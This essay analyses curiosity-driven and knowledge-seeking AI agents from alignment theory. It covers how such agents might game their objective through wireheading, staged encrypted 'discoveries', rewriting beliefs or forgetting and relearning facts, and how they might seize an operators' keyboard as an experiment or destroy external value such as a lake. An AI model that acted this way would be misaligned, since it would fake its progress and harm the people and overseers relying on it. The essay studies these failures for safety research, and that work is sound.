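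The agent could build a machine that rolls dice a thousand times a second and watch the results, rather than come across the television by chance. The machine would supply high scores without limit, whatever happens elsewhere, just as the constant reward of 1 does for the reward-seeker.

The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues would soon have little left to learn from the dice. Orseau also expected it to behave better than its predecessor in deterministic environments, exploring elsewhere and returning from time to time instead of concentrating on one source of information for too long. The claim that knowledge can't be faked therefore applies to the information-seeking agent, but not to every agent that researchers have called knowledge-seeking.

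### Artificial worlds and staged discoveries

Even the information-seeking agent has no preference for learning about nature. A computer game is part of its environment, and the agent can form hypotheses about the game's rules just as it can about the habits of birds. If watching a forest yields 0.1 bits per step and an unfamiliar game yields 2, the agent will play the game.

Ring and Orseau describe their agent as interested in every part of its environment, "especially the inner, more complex environment". Although the real world surely contains more to learn than any game within it, the agent's choice depends on what it can learn within its horizon, and people can design a game that provides new information much faster than a forest does. The agent would leave the game once it had mastered the rules, unless someone kept adding new ones. By its own measure it would not be cheating, even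 if its designer had hoped for discoveries in ecology.

An agent with unlimited computing power couldn't learn anything from writing such a game, because it would know everything the game could do as soon as it had written it. But a limited agent can write a short program whose output it can't predict, so Orseau's explanation, that the agent already knows what it would introduce, doesn't apply to it.

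Critics made this objection to a related proposal before Ring and Orseau's paper. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that progress in compressing one's observations explains essential aspects of curiosity, art, science and jokes. According to *unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, he proposed in a 2009 talk that this progress was the best and most moral utility function for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied from the audience that such an AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros with random keys and then reveal the keys. Each stream would look like noise until the AI had the key, and would then compress to almost nothing, which would count as enormous progress.

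Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* examines a similar thought experiment, credited to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose the seed has 20 bits and the sequence has a million. An agent that is too slow to find the pattern has to store the whole sequence. When it reads the seed, it can replace the sequence with the seed and the generator's code, which saves nearly a million bits. Larger seeds and longer sequences can make the saving arbitrarily large.

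Looks shows that this depends on how the agent accounts for computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, it can compress the sequence without the seed. It stores the beginning of the sequence and a program that tries the 1,048,576 possible seeds until one reproduces that beginning, so reading the seed later brings no progress. If the agent slightly penalizes computing time, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior, which favors programs that run quickly, reading the seed saves only about 4 bits in this example, and the saving grows with the logarithm of the seed's length.

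The exact information-seeking agent is in a similar position. If it has one hypothesis for each seed, it can expect to gain at most 20 bits from the million symbols, and nearly all of that would come from the first few dozen symbols. But every agent anyone can build is limited, and Looks notes that Schmidhuber intended his principle for such agents.

Looks suggests weighting the data so that the agent gets credit for progress on books or human faces but none for progress on a pseudorandom sequence. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. A designer would then have to decide which knowledge is worth having, and the agent would no longer pursue information gain alone.

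More recent work on compression progress doesn't remove the problem. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) define interestingness as a way to identify where future progress is likely, based on past progress. They prove that expected progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. This heuristic is useful for choosing research problems, but an agent that relied on it could mistake a machine that staged regular breakthroughs for a promising subject.

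A limited agent can learn something true from its own computations, such as the trillionth digit of π. With the encrypted stream, however, it makes simple data hard to read so that it can be rewarded for reading them again. An objective that counts only progress does not distinguish between these two activities.

### When curiosity becomes a reward

The agents in these arguments calculate how much they would learn from each plan and choose the best one. Many working systems are built differently. In the design Schmidhuber describes in his review, one part of the system measures the model's improvement and produces an intrinsic reward, and a separate reward optimizer learns behavior that increases future rewards. The measure of learning is then a number in the computer's memory that an agent can tamper with.

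*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents wireheading by distinguishing the inner reward from the observed reward, which the agent receives after a "self-delusion function" is applied to the inner reward. Normally the two are equal. If the agent changes its reward sensor to always report 1, the observed reward is 1 regardless of the inner reward.

Now let the inner reward be the measured information gain. Suppose the system records 0.3 bits for a good experiment, and the agent discovers a command that sets the record to 1,000. If the agent pursues the recorded number, the argument for Statement 1 applies to it, even if the number is called "curiosity". An agent that plans by expected information gain would have little reason to repeat the command, since it wouldn't learn anything more from it. A neural network trained on the recorded number might behave like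 either agent or neither, because training reinforces whatever behavior scored well and may never expose the network to the command.

There is little evidence about how often wireheading happens. In 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* described empirical demonstrations as limited, despite an extensive theoretical literature. As a general remedy, it proposes building systems in which agents don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them.

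Even an agent that would never settle into wireheading may have a reason to try it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a reward-seeking agent that finds two world models plausible. In one, its reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard. In the other, more benign model, seizing the keyboard would bring little reward because it wouldn't satisfy the operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard as a test, since it could then adapt its strategy to the result. The paper proposes a pessimistic agent that judges an action by the least favorable of its plausible models, so it would leave the keyboard alone.

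The two models predict different results, so the experiment is informative, and a knowledge-seeking agent needs no later reward to find it worthwhile. The agent would probably lose interest afterwards, but even a single attempt could do a lot of damage. The same paper suggests that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

### Caring about the world instead of the observations

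Hibbard wrote *Model-based Utility Functions* partly as a reply to Ring and Orseau. He regarded knowledge-seeking agents as too specialized and wanted a remedy for wireheading that would work in agents people might build for many purposes. His agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility depends on what is true in the model, not directly on what it observes. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he relies on his idea of how they are, and he wouldn't want a delusion that made this idea less accurate.

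His main example is a small world with three on/off variables that run through a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can observe two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third. It can also overwrite its own view of the two it observes, which serves as a delusion box. It estimates the third variable correctly 99% of the time while it watches the other two, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, if it permanently overwrites its view of them. Even one step of delusion slightly reduces its accuracy, so it never uses the box.

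In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it observes directly. The variable is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth, so an attentive agent is right 87.5% of the time and a deluded one 50%. In both examples, the agent needs accurate information to achieve something else, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent wants information for its own sake.

Hibbard acknowledges that he gives two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. His solution depends on the world being unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world, so its utility function gives it no reason to avoid the delusion box. A knowledge-seeking agent that has learned everything about such a world is equally indifferent to the box.

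Hibbard's approach also requires the designer to specify something that the agent can find in its model. To value John Smith's health, the agent must recognize John Smith and his health. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that errors in the model can be worse than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head.

These examples count against Orseau's suggestion that only knowledge-seeking resists such fakery. They also show that an agent can have a reason to keep its observations accurate and still value something else that matters to people, provided someone can specify it well enough.

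### Being misled by others

Statement 4 concerns only the agent's reluctance to deceive itself. That reluctance is different from being hard to deceive, and neither would stop the agent from lying to people. The agent writes the box's program and knows what it does. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment can't access that program, which rules out interference. Neither condition holds if someone secretly edits the agent's camera feed.

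Suppose another person supplies the strips for testing whether the jar holds salt or sugar. The strips are supposedly 90% reliable, but the agent gives a 1% probability to their being fakes that always indicate salt. It again starts with equal weights on salt and sugar. After four strips that indicate salt, it is 98.5% sure of salt and only 3% sure that the strips are fakes. After 40, it thinks they are more likely fake than not, since genuine strips should have indicated sugar a few times by then. After 100, it is almost certain that they are fakes, and its probability for salt is back to 50%.

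A more careful forger would make the strips indicate sugar 10% of the time, exactly as genuine strips would if the jar held salt. No number of these strips would reveal the forgery. If the agent's prior gives such fakes a probability of 1%, it ends up 99% sure of salt even when the jar holds sugar. It has 0.08 bits of uncertainty left, so it would use an independent laboratory test only if it had nothing better to investigate.

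Curiosity helps when the agent has such a test. The information-seeking agent is guaranteed to make accurate predictions about the laboratory too, as long as it can still reach the laboratory and its hypotheses include the true environment with the forger in it. But if the forger controls every instrument, the agent can learn to predict the forged results perfectly without ever finding out what is in the jar.

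Forgers could also change the agent's record of what it has seen. Orseau told MIRI that future systems will probably face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts". He and Ring had studied agents whose environment can read and write their memory of past interactions, and he said changes to that memory appear difficult for the agent to notice in general.

Someone may be able to influence a knowledge-seeking agent without forging anything. The agent goes wherever it expects to learn most, so a person who can supply it with good puzzles can decide where it spends its time. It would learn something real from each puzzle, and its objective gives it no reason to object to being led.

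## What if it can alter its own memory or beliefs?

The delusion box changes what the agent observes but does not edit its memory or beliefs. An agent running on a real computer could overwrite both. It might then be credited with far more information gain than there is to learn, either by lowering its belief in a fact before confirming it or by forgetting the fact and learning it again. Whether these tricks work depends on which beliefs the designer uses to calculate the gain.

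### Why the theory keeps the agent outside

In the standard theory, the environment can't affect the calculation that picks the agent's next action. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau called this framework dualist because it places the agent's mind outside the world. He thought it very useful in practice, since it avoids many complications. Such an agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and motors, but not what happens if the anvil hits its computer and changes how it calculates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls an agent outside its world Alexei and one embedded in it Emmy, and describes AIXI as a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei.

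Ring and Orseau relaxed the assumption in steps. Their 2011 companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, let the environment read the agent's code and let the agent rewrite it. This made the agent "mortal", because it could change itself into something that no longer pursued its utility. The delusion-box paper then let the environment write the code too, and two 2012 papers extended the analysis to the agent's memory and the computer that runs it.

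### Rewriting a belief

Suppose the jar holds salt, the agent gives salt and sugar equal weight, and the laboratory test is always right. The test raises the weight of salt from 1/2 to 1, a gain of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the agent first rewrites its belief in salt to 1/1,024, the gain from the same test is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, even though the agent ends up with the same belief in both cases.

The agent can't count on the 10 bits in advance, because it doesn't know that the jar holds salt. If the jar held sugar, the rewrite would have made the agent nearly certain of the right answer, and the test would yield only 0.001 bits. Before the rewrite, the agent considers the two cases equally likely, so its expected score is about 5 bits. That is five times the 1 bit it would expect without the rewrite, and it grows without limit as the agent sets its belief in salt closer to zero.

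An agent that already knows the answer can be sure of scoring the full 10 bits. The table gives the expected score, in bits, for one laboratory test under three ways of planning.

| Belief in salt before the rewrite | Belief after the rewrite | Old beliefs score the gain | Old beliefs predict, new beliefs score | New beliefs predict and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 (no change) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
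| 1/2 | 1/1024 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/1024 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |

An agent that plans as in the last column predicts what it will learn using its altered beliefs. It has no reason to lower its belief in salt to 1/1024, because it would then expect the test to indicate sugar and to learn almost nothing from it. But it has a reason to forget that the jar holds salt, because it would then expect to learn 1 bit. Only an agent that measures information gain from its old beliefs has no incentive to make either change.

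The choice between defining information gain as the divergence or as the fall in entropy made no difference to an agent that couldn't modify itself, but it matters for one that can. After the rewrite to 1/1024, the agent has only 0.01 bits of entropy left to lose, so the test earns it 0.01 bits under the entropy definition and 10 under the divergence. The divergence can therefore reward the agent for giving itself false doubts. But if the entropy definition counts every fall in entropy, including one that the agent causes by editing its beliefs, the agent can score 1 bit by writing down that the jar holds sugar, whether or not it does.

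### Forgetting and relearning

If the agent resets its belief to 1/2 after each test, it can gain 1 bit per test forever. The limit on total gain no longer holds because the intermediate weights don't cancel. One test ends with the weight of salt at 1, and the next starts with it at 1/2. After 100 tests, the agent has recorded 100 bits about a jar that held only 1 bit of information.

An agent with limited memory could keep earning reward by relearning what it has forgotten, without editing its memory. Suppose it remembers only its 100 most recent results and repeatedly visits 101 rooms in the same order, each containing a coin glued to a table. By the time it returns to a room, it has forgotten whether that coin shows heads or tails, so every visit yields 1 bit. After 100,000 visits it has scored 100,000 bits, although the coins hold only 101 bits of information.

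Working systems often measure information gain using the beliefs they currently store. VIME compares the bell curves that represent its beliefs before and after each observation, so anything that widened the curves again would make later observations look more informative. The ensembles that forget a familiar place and return to relearn it already do something similar by accident. A system would have to learn that its own actions can cause forgetting before it could do this on purpose.

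An agent with a small memory can keep notes in the world. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see paths through space needed less memory to learn a good policy. The agent in the building could write "heads" or "tails" on each door. But if only the beliefs inside the agent count, reading its own note would also score 1 bit. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat the notes as part of the agent's memory, and then decide which other parts of the building also count as memory.

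### Scoring by the original prior

Ring and Orseau's early agent gains nothing by rewriting its beliefs or erasing its memory, because its utility, −ρ(history), uses the prior it started with, whatever it believes later. In the jar example, two programs start with half the weight each and the test eliminates one, so the utility afterward is −1/2 whether or not the agent rewrote its beliefs first. A second test eliminates nothing more, so forgetting the result and learning it again leaves the utility at −1/2.

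Rewriting its beliefs can also reduce how much this agent learns. An altered agent whose belief in salt was 1/1024 would expect to learn almost nothing from the laboratory and might never go there. Ring and Orseau's self-modifying version accounts for this by predicting what the altered program would do and scoring the result with the present utility function. A designer could give the information-seeking agent the same protection by calculating every gain from the complete history and the original prior.

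*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) generalizes the argument to agents that can replace their policy or utility function at any step. It concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

Each requirement rules out a different failure. An agent that doesn't anticipate the consequences of changing itself predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, so it might install an update that sharpens its camera slightly but disables its planner. In the paper's example of the other failure, an agent that is supposed to play chess through a text interface discovers that it can type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. If it evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then, typing the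 command is the best available action.

When both requirements hold, Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. Hibbard had proved only that at least one is. The designer doesn't need to punish changes, so the agent can still make harmless ones, such as speeding up its code.

The proof also assumes that two histories with the same actions and observations have the same utility, regardless of how the agent modified itself. Scoring information gain from rewritten beliefs violates this assumption, because the same test scores 1 bit in one case and 10 in another. The 2011 utility satisfies it. Everitt and colleagues keep the agent's beliefs fixed, so they don't model belief rewriting directly. But if the record of the history stays intact, a rewritten belief matters only through the actions it leads to, so one can treat it as a change of policy, which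 they do model.

They also assume that observations don't depend on how the agent has changed itself. The "Simpleton Gambit", from the 2011 companion paper, breaks this assumption. In the version described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can get an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything afterward except some default action, and a utility maximizer would accept.

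For a knowledge-seeker, the equivalent offer would be a stream of observations that eliminates more hypotheses than the agent could eliminate by acting. Under the 2011 utility, the agent should accept, since the weight of the remaining programs falls as the observations arrive, even if the agent can no longer understand them. Using the original prior keeps false beliefs from affecting the score, but the score measures what the history contains, whether or not anyone still knows it.

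The history must also be genuine. Suppose the agent fills its memory with the results of 1,000 coin flips that never happened, then deletes the evidence that it did so. Very few programs reproduce that record, so the utility of the remembered history is close to its maximum of zero. But the actual history includes the command that wrote the record, and every program with a writable memory predicts that the record will then appear. The utility of the actual history therefore hardly changes. The agent will leave its memory alone only if it scores plans by what would happen, regardless of what it would remember afterward.

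### When the environment rewrites its memory

Even if an agent has no wish to falsify its memory, something else may do so. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell. It can sometimes detect a forgery by checking its record for actions it would not have taken. But the environment can wait until the agent has run ten experiments, then delete the last five from the record and change the result of the latest one that remains. If the environment keeps doing this, the record grows and every action in it looks like one the agent would have taken, although about half of the experiments are missing.

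A trustworthy clock would expose the missing entries, so the forger has to invent a history of the right length by predicting what the agent would have done at every step. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can do this indefinitely to a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent, because both can settle into predictable behavior, but that it can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times. If an environment could always predict the agent's next action, another environment could differ from it in the result of an action that the agent never takes. The agent would never discover the difference, which contradicts Orseau's convergence proof.

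They present this as an argument rather than a proof, and they admit that the forger might turn a genuine history into a false one by some simple rule, such as swapping symbols, without predicting anything. The argument also assumes that no computable environment can calculate the exact agent's choices. But a working approximation is an ordinary program, so a forger with a copy and a faster computer could calculate its choices in advance. If the environment can also change the agent's code, checking old actions against the present code no longer proves anything. Orseau and Ring left this case open.

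Memory loss also changes which behavior is best. In one of their examples, the environment resets the agent's memory at every step and gives a reward only if the agent does something different from what it did at the second step. A deterministic agent always finds the same memory, so it always does the same thing and never gets the reward. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin gets it half the time. A deterministic knowledge-seeker would have the same problem if it had to do something different to open a door, because it would repeat one experiment forever without remembering that it had already done it.

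Orseau and Ring then tried to design an agent that knows its memory may be false. To choose an action, this agent must predict what it will do after receiving its next memory. But its future self won't know what came before, so it will have to consider every past that could have produced that memory, including its own choices in each, and the calculation never ends. They avoided this regress by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length and asking how often each environment would produce the agent's current memory.

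Suppose the memory contains 20 ones. An environment that copies the agent's actions into memory produces this record for only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 binary actions, while an environment that always writes ones produces it whatever the agent does. If both had the same prior, the agent would consider the second far more likely. However, the method needs a rule for weighting early and late moments, and Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

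### An agent computed by its own world

In all of these models, a separate machine of unlimited speed still runs the agent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed it and let the environment compute the agent. Let a state be the contents of the agent's part of the world at one step. The value of the states so far is then

value(states) = Σ ρ(next state | states) × [weight × u(states and next) + value(states and next)]

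where the sum covers every possible next state. The earlier equations picked the best action at each step, but this one does not, because the environment now produces the agent's choices along with everything else. The only choice left belongs to the designer, who looks for the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value.

The program need not contain the utility function u. "Knowledge-seeking" then describes the designer's standard for selecting programs, and the designer must decide which part of the world u depends on. Orseau and Ring allow u to cover a block of memory or the entire environment. If u depends only on the information gains recorded in the block, the best program may be one that keeps forgetting and relearning the same fact. If u covers the surrounding world and scores actual histories by the original prior, repeating this cycle adds nothing to the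 program's score.

Embedding also weakens the guarantees we can make about the agent. Orseau and Ring point out that when an environment contains the agent's code, it can give that agent no reward and give every other agent the maximum. So no reward-seeker can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. The same construction works for knowledge, because an environment can blank one program's sensors and show everything to the rest.

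**Limited computation.** An embedded agent has only the time and memory that its world provides. It can't store an endless history or recalculate every gain from the original prior, so the safer way of scoring is also the one that needs more memory and computation. The agent will also make mistakes when it judges changes to its own code. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether the incentive to preserve one's goals carries over to agents embedded in their environment, which may also change themselves indirectly by influencing an operator or exploiting a bug. If an agent wrongly approves one harmful change in a hundred, it has a 63% chance of approving at least one of the first hundred harmful changes it considers, and the damaged version then judges the next proposal.

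An agent that runs on a computer in the world it is trying to predict must also predict itself, because even working out the consequences of an action uses the computer and so changes that world. Orseau and Ring's equation sidesteps this problem, since the program with the highest value handles self-reference to the extent that is useful in its environment, but the equation doesn't show how the program does this. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof. If the proof system is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

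**Damage to the updating rule.** Suppose a fault makes the agent count every test strip twice. One 90% reliable strip should move the agent from 50% to 90% sure of salt, but the agent becomes 98.8% sure and records a gain of 0.9 bits instead of 0.53. If the agent scores gain from its current beliefs, the fault looks like an improvement.

The agent might still discover the fault. Over many jars, it would expect a second strip to agree with the first 89% of the time, but they would agree only 82% of the time. To explain the difference, it would need a hypothesis about its own updating rule, but AIXI's hypotheses cover only the environment. According to Orseau and Ring, an agent whose code and memory are in its environment can in principle make predictions about them. But if the fault also deleted every result that contradicted a forecast, the agent's records would contain no disagreements,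 however many strips it used.

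## Which traps does it avoid, and which does it enter?

An agent can lose the ability to learn by damaging its own updating rule or by entering a trap, a situation it can never leave. Orseau and colleagues report that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to traps. It avoids them because a trap would deprive it of future information, so this avoidance doesn't protect anything else that people could lose permanently.

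### Two kinds of trap

Some traps end the agent's learning. If it drives its only body off a cliff, its camera goes dark and nothing it does afterward changes what it observes. Other traps destroy only external value. If the agent releases a foreign fish into a lake and the fish wipes out the native species, nobody can undo the loss, but the agent's instruments still work and it may have as much left to learn as before.

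Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, derived an equation that shows why the agent treats the two cases differently:

value of an action = expected gain now + expected value of the situation it leads to

The value of a situation is the information the agent can still expect to gain from there if it acts as well as possible. After a fall from the cliff, this value is zero, however interesting the fall might be. For the lake, it is as large as before, so the agent has no reason to hold back.

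Whether a situation counts as a trap therefore depends on the objective. A sealed room that never changes and always gives the maximum reward would be ideal for AIXI, but a knowledge-seeking agent would stop learning there. An information-seeking agent might let itself be locked in a prison with a good library if it expected to learn more inside than outside. An entropy-seeking agent would do well in a cell containing only the display with four random symbols, which would give it 2 bits per look forever.

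The same equation gives three conditions for avoiding a trap. The agent's hypotheses must predict the trap, since an agent that is nearly certain the ground continues will drive over the edge. Its planning horizon must also be long enough to include the learning it would lose. The planner in AIXIjs looks six steps ahead, so it counts at most six steps of lost learning for a cliff. Finally, the expected loss must be greater than what the agent would gain by entering the trap.

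### The lever

Suppose an agent can collect 5 bits from harmless experiments and 1 more bit by pulling a lever. The pull has a 10% chance of ending the agent's learning before it gets that bit. All the agent's hypotheses assign the same 10% chance, so surviving a pull teaches it nothing about the risk.

The agent expects 0.9 × (1 + 5) = 5.4 bits if it pulls the lever now, compared with 5 if it never pulls. If the risk were 20% instead of 10%, pulling now would give an expected 4.8 bits, so never pulling would be better. But at either risk, the agent expects the most if it collects the 5 harmless bits first and then pulls, which gives 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 bits at 10% and 5.8 at 20%. The table adds a very dangerous lever and one that ruins a lake without affecting the agent's learning.

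| Effect of the lever | Pull now (bits) | Pull last (bits) | Never pull (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending learning | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 20% chance of ending learning | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 99% chance of ending learning | 0.06 | 5.01 | 5 |
| Certain ruin of a lake | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The agent saves the potentially fatal experiment for last. At any risk below 100%, pulling the lever last is better than never pulling it, because by then the agent has nothing else left to learn. In the lake case, it has no reason to wait. If 2 of the 5 harmless bits were in the lake and pulling the lever would destroy them, the agent would study the lake first and then ruin it.

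Uncertainty about the danger can make the lever more attractive. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the lever is deadly every time and a 90% chance that it is safe. Suppose also that, if the lever is deadly, the agent would see its screen go dark before it stopped learning. By pulling the lever now, the agent would also learn which hypothesis is true. This adds 0.47 bits, raising the plan's value from 5.4 bits to 5.87.

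The agent may use a safe test if it has one. If it could inspect the wiring first and pull the lever only if it was safe, it would expect to gain 6.37 bits. That is more than it would expect from pulling the lever immediately, but the same as from collecting the harmless bits first and then pulling the lever without inspecting it. Once the agent has nothing else to learn, its objective no longer gives it a reason to prefer the inspection, unless a fatal pull would end its learning before it saw the result.

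### What discounting changes

If the agent discounts future gains, the order depends on how quickly it can collect the harmless bits. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the risk is 10%. If the harmless experiments yield 1 bit per step for five steps, pulling the lever last is worth 4.63 bits and pulling it first is worth 4.22, so the agent still waits. If they yield 0.1 bits per step for 50 steps, pulling it last is worth 1.00 and pulling it first is worth 1.71, so the agent pulls the lever at once. It would do so at any risk up to about 47%.

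Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the chance that the agent can stay in the environment at each step. An agent with a factor of 0.9 therefore plans as if it had a 10% chance of having to leave at every step. For this agent, pulling a lever with a 10% chance of ending its learning reduces the value of its future no more than waiting one step does.

A more patient agent waits longer before pulling the lever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10% risk, it pulls the lever once the harmless experiments yield less than about 0.08 bits per step. If the risk is 99%, it waits until they yield less than about 0.0001 bits per step. If the harmless gains keep shrinking toward zero, the agent eventually pulls the lever at any risk below 100%.

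An agent that doesn't discount but knows when its life will end waits until its last step to pull the lever. If its life never ends and the harmless gains shrink without ever reaching zero, it has no best plan. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, but waiting forever is worse because the agent then never gets the lever's bit.

### Ergodicity and optimism

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the term strictly. An environment is ergodic if the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps, whatever policy it follows. It is weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, at least one policy makes this possible. Cohen and colleagues use "ergodic" more loosely, to mean that a suitable policy can always get the agent back, and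 they point out that such an environment contains no real danger because the agent can recover from every mistake.

Many guarantees depend on this assumption. The thesis cites a limit on regret, the reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy. The limit grows in proportion to the environment's diameter, which is the average number of steps a policy needs to get from one state to any other. A trap makes the diameter infinite and the limit useless. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a similar rule of thumb, that an agent can learn a set of environments if no mistake made in a short time is too harmful in any of them. It adds that the real world is full of traps, most notably death.

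Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of ergodicity, that every mistake is reversible, with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

Optimistic exploration works well when mistakes are reversible. An optimistic agent acts on the most favorable hypothesis it still considers plausible. It collects the reward if that hypothesis is right, and otherwise drops the hypothesis and goes back. Cohen and colleagues report that optimism achieves the weak guarantee in a restricted set of environments.

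Optimism can lead an agent into a trap it can't leave. Suppose an agent gets half a point per step where it is, and it finds a one-way door. It assigns a 5% probability to getting one point per step forever behind the door, and 95% to getting nothing. An optimistic agent that considers 5% plausible goes through. AIXI expects only 0.05 points per step behind the door, so it stays.

An information-seeking agent ignores the points. Its first observation in the room would settle the question, for an expected gain of 0.29 bits, and leave it nothing more to learn either way. If it could still collect 5 bits outside, it would do that before going through the door. If it already knew that the room gave a full point forever, it would have no reason to go in, while AIXI and the optimistic agent would enter immediately. It enters unknown places because its hypotheses disagree about what is there, rather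 than because they might give many points, which is the optimistic agent's reason.

Thompson sampling has a similar weakness, because it sometimes acts on a false hypothesis in which a trap is harmless. *computational complexity of rl with traps* concludes that the method is more or less guaranteed to enter any trap, given enough time.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved that if a reward-seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, every event eventually happens or becomes inaccessible to it. The proof relies on their No Heaven Assumption, that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

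An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognizable situation from which some computable plan has at least some fixed probability of bringing the event about within a fixed number of steps. The proof shows that the agent will carry out every such plan again and again.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent carries out a plan three times and never again, although the right situation keeps recurring. A second world could behave exactly like the first until the fourth attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. A computer program can generate this world, so the agent's guarantee must hold there too. But the agent sees the same history in both worlds, so it never makes the fourth attempt in the second world either. Each time the situation recurs, the agent could get a value of 1 by making that attempt, but the No Heaven Assumption keeps its actual value below 1 by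 a lasting margin. Its performance therefore never approaches the best possible, which contradicts the guarantee.

The agent makes infinitely many attempts as long as the event remains accessible, so the event happens with probability 1. For example, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it still hasn't happened is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000.

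If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They note that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity to become unable to do so. They deliberately avoid choosing one definition of destruction because the theorem holds for every event, including the ruin of a lake, whether or not the agent survives.

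They proved a slightly weaker version for agents with only the weak guarantee, such as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's steps. They add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything in this way even if the environment contains a heaven.

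AIXI can avoid this because it may stop exploring, as in the earlier choice between "up" and "down". Cohen and colleagues calculate a similar case, in which the agent begins with a 50% probability that "down" will never give a reward and has a discount factor of 0.9. Trying "down" once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, another try is worth at most about 0.46. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, because thorough exploration is dangerous. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it.

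The theorem does not establish when an event will happen, and it doesn't cover dangers that are available only a few times. For example, an agent that could open a dam's gates only during a single year might never open them. The result is still worrying because asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement, which even an agent trapped in a pit can meet.

### Does the theorem cover a pure knowledge-seeker?

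The theorem, as stated, doesn't apply to a knowledge-seeking agent. Its proof uses a world in which one more attempt brings endless reward, and only an agent that values reward falls short by ignoring that possibility. A knowledge-seeker would find the endless reward uninformative. The strong optimality that Orseau proved for his agent concerns knowledge, so it doesn't make the theorem apply either.

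However, a similar argument works with surprise in place of reward. Suppose the information-seeking agent has carried out a plan three times and puts off the fourth attempt. One of its hypotheses agrees with the truth about everything so far but predicts a different observation after the fourth attempt. If this hypothesis has a weight of 0.1% and the true one 99.9%, the expected gain from the fourth attempt stays at 0.011 bits for as long as the agent waits, just as the expected gain from pressing the red button stayed at 0.08 bits while the agent pressed blue.

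With a finite-entropy prior and geometric discounting, the value of the agent's whole future must shrink toward zero. That value can't stay below 0.011 bits while a plan worth 0.011 bits is still available, so the agent must eventually make the fourth attempt. Another hypothesis predicts a surprise on the fifth attempt, and so on without end. By the same repetition argument as before, every event that remains accessible eventually happens, and this version doesn't need the No Heaven Assumption.

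This reasoning goes beyond Cohen and colleagues' theorem and applies only to an exact agent that considers all computable environments. It is compatible with the 2013 result if "avoids" means that the agent stays out of a trap as long as it would lose more information than it would gain by entering. As the agent learns more, it has less information left to lose, so the protection weakens, as it did with the lever.

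If the prior has infinite entropy, the agent's information gains need not shrink toward zero, so it might always have something better to do than make the fourth attempt. But this argument doesn't guarantee that it will, and a trap that destroys only external value wouldn't reduce the information the agent could gain elsewhere.

### Objections and replies

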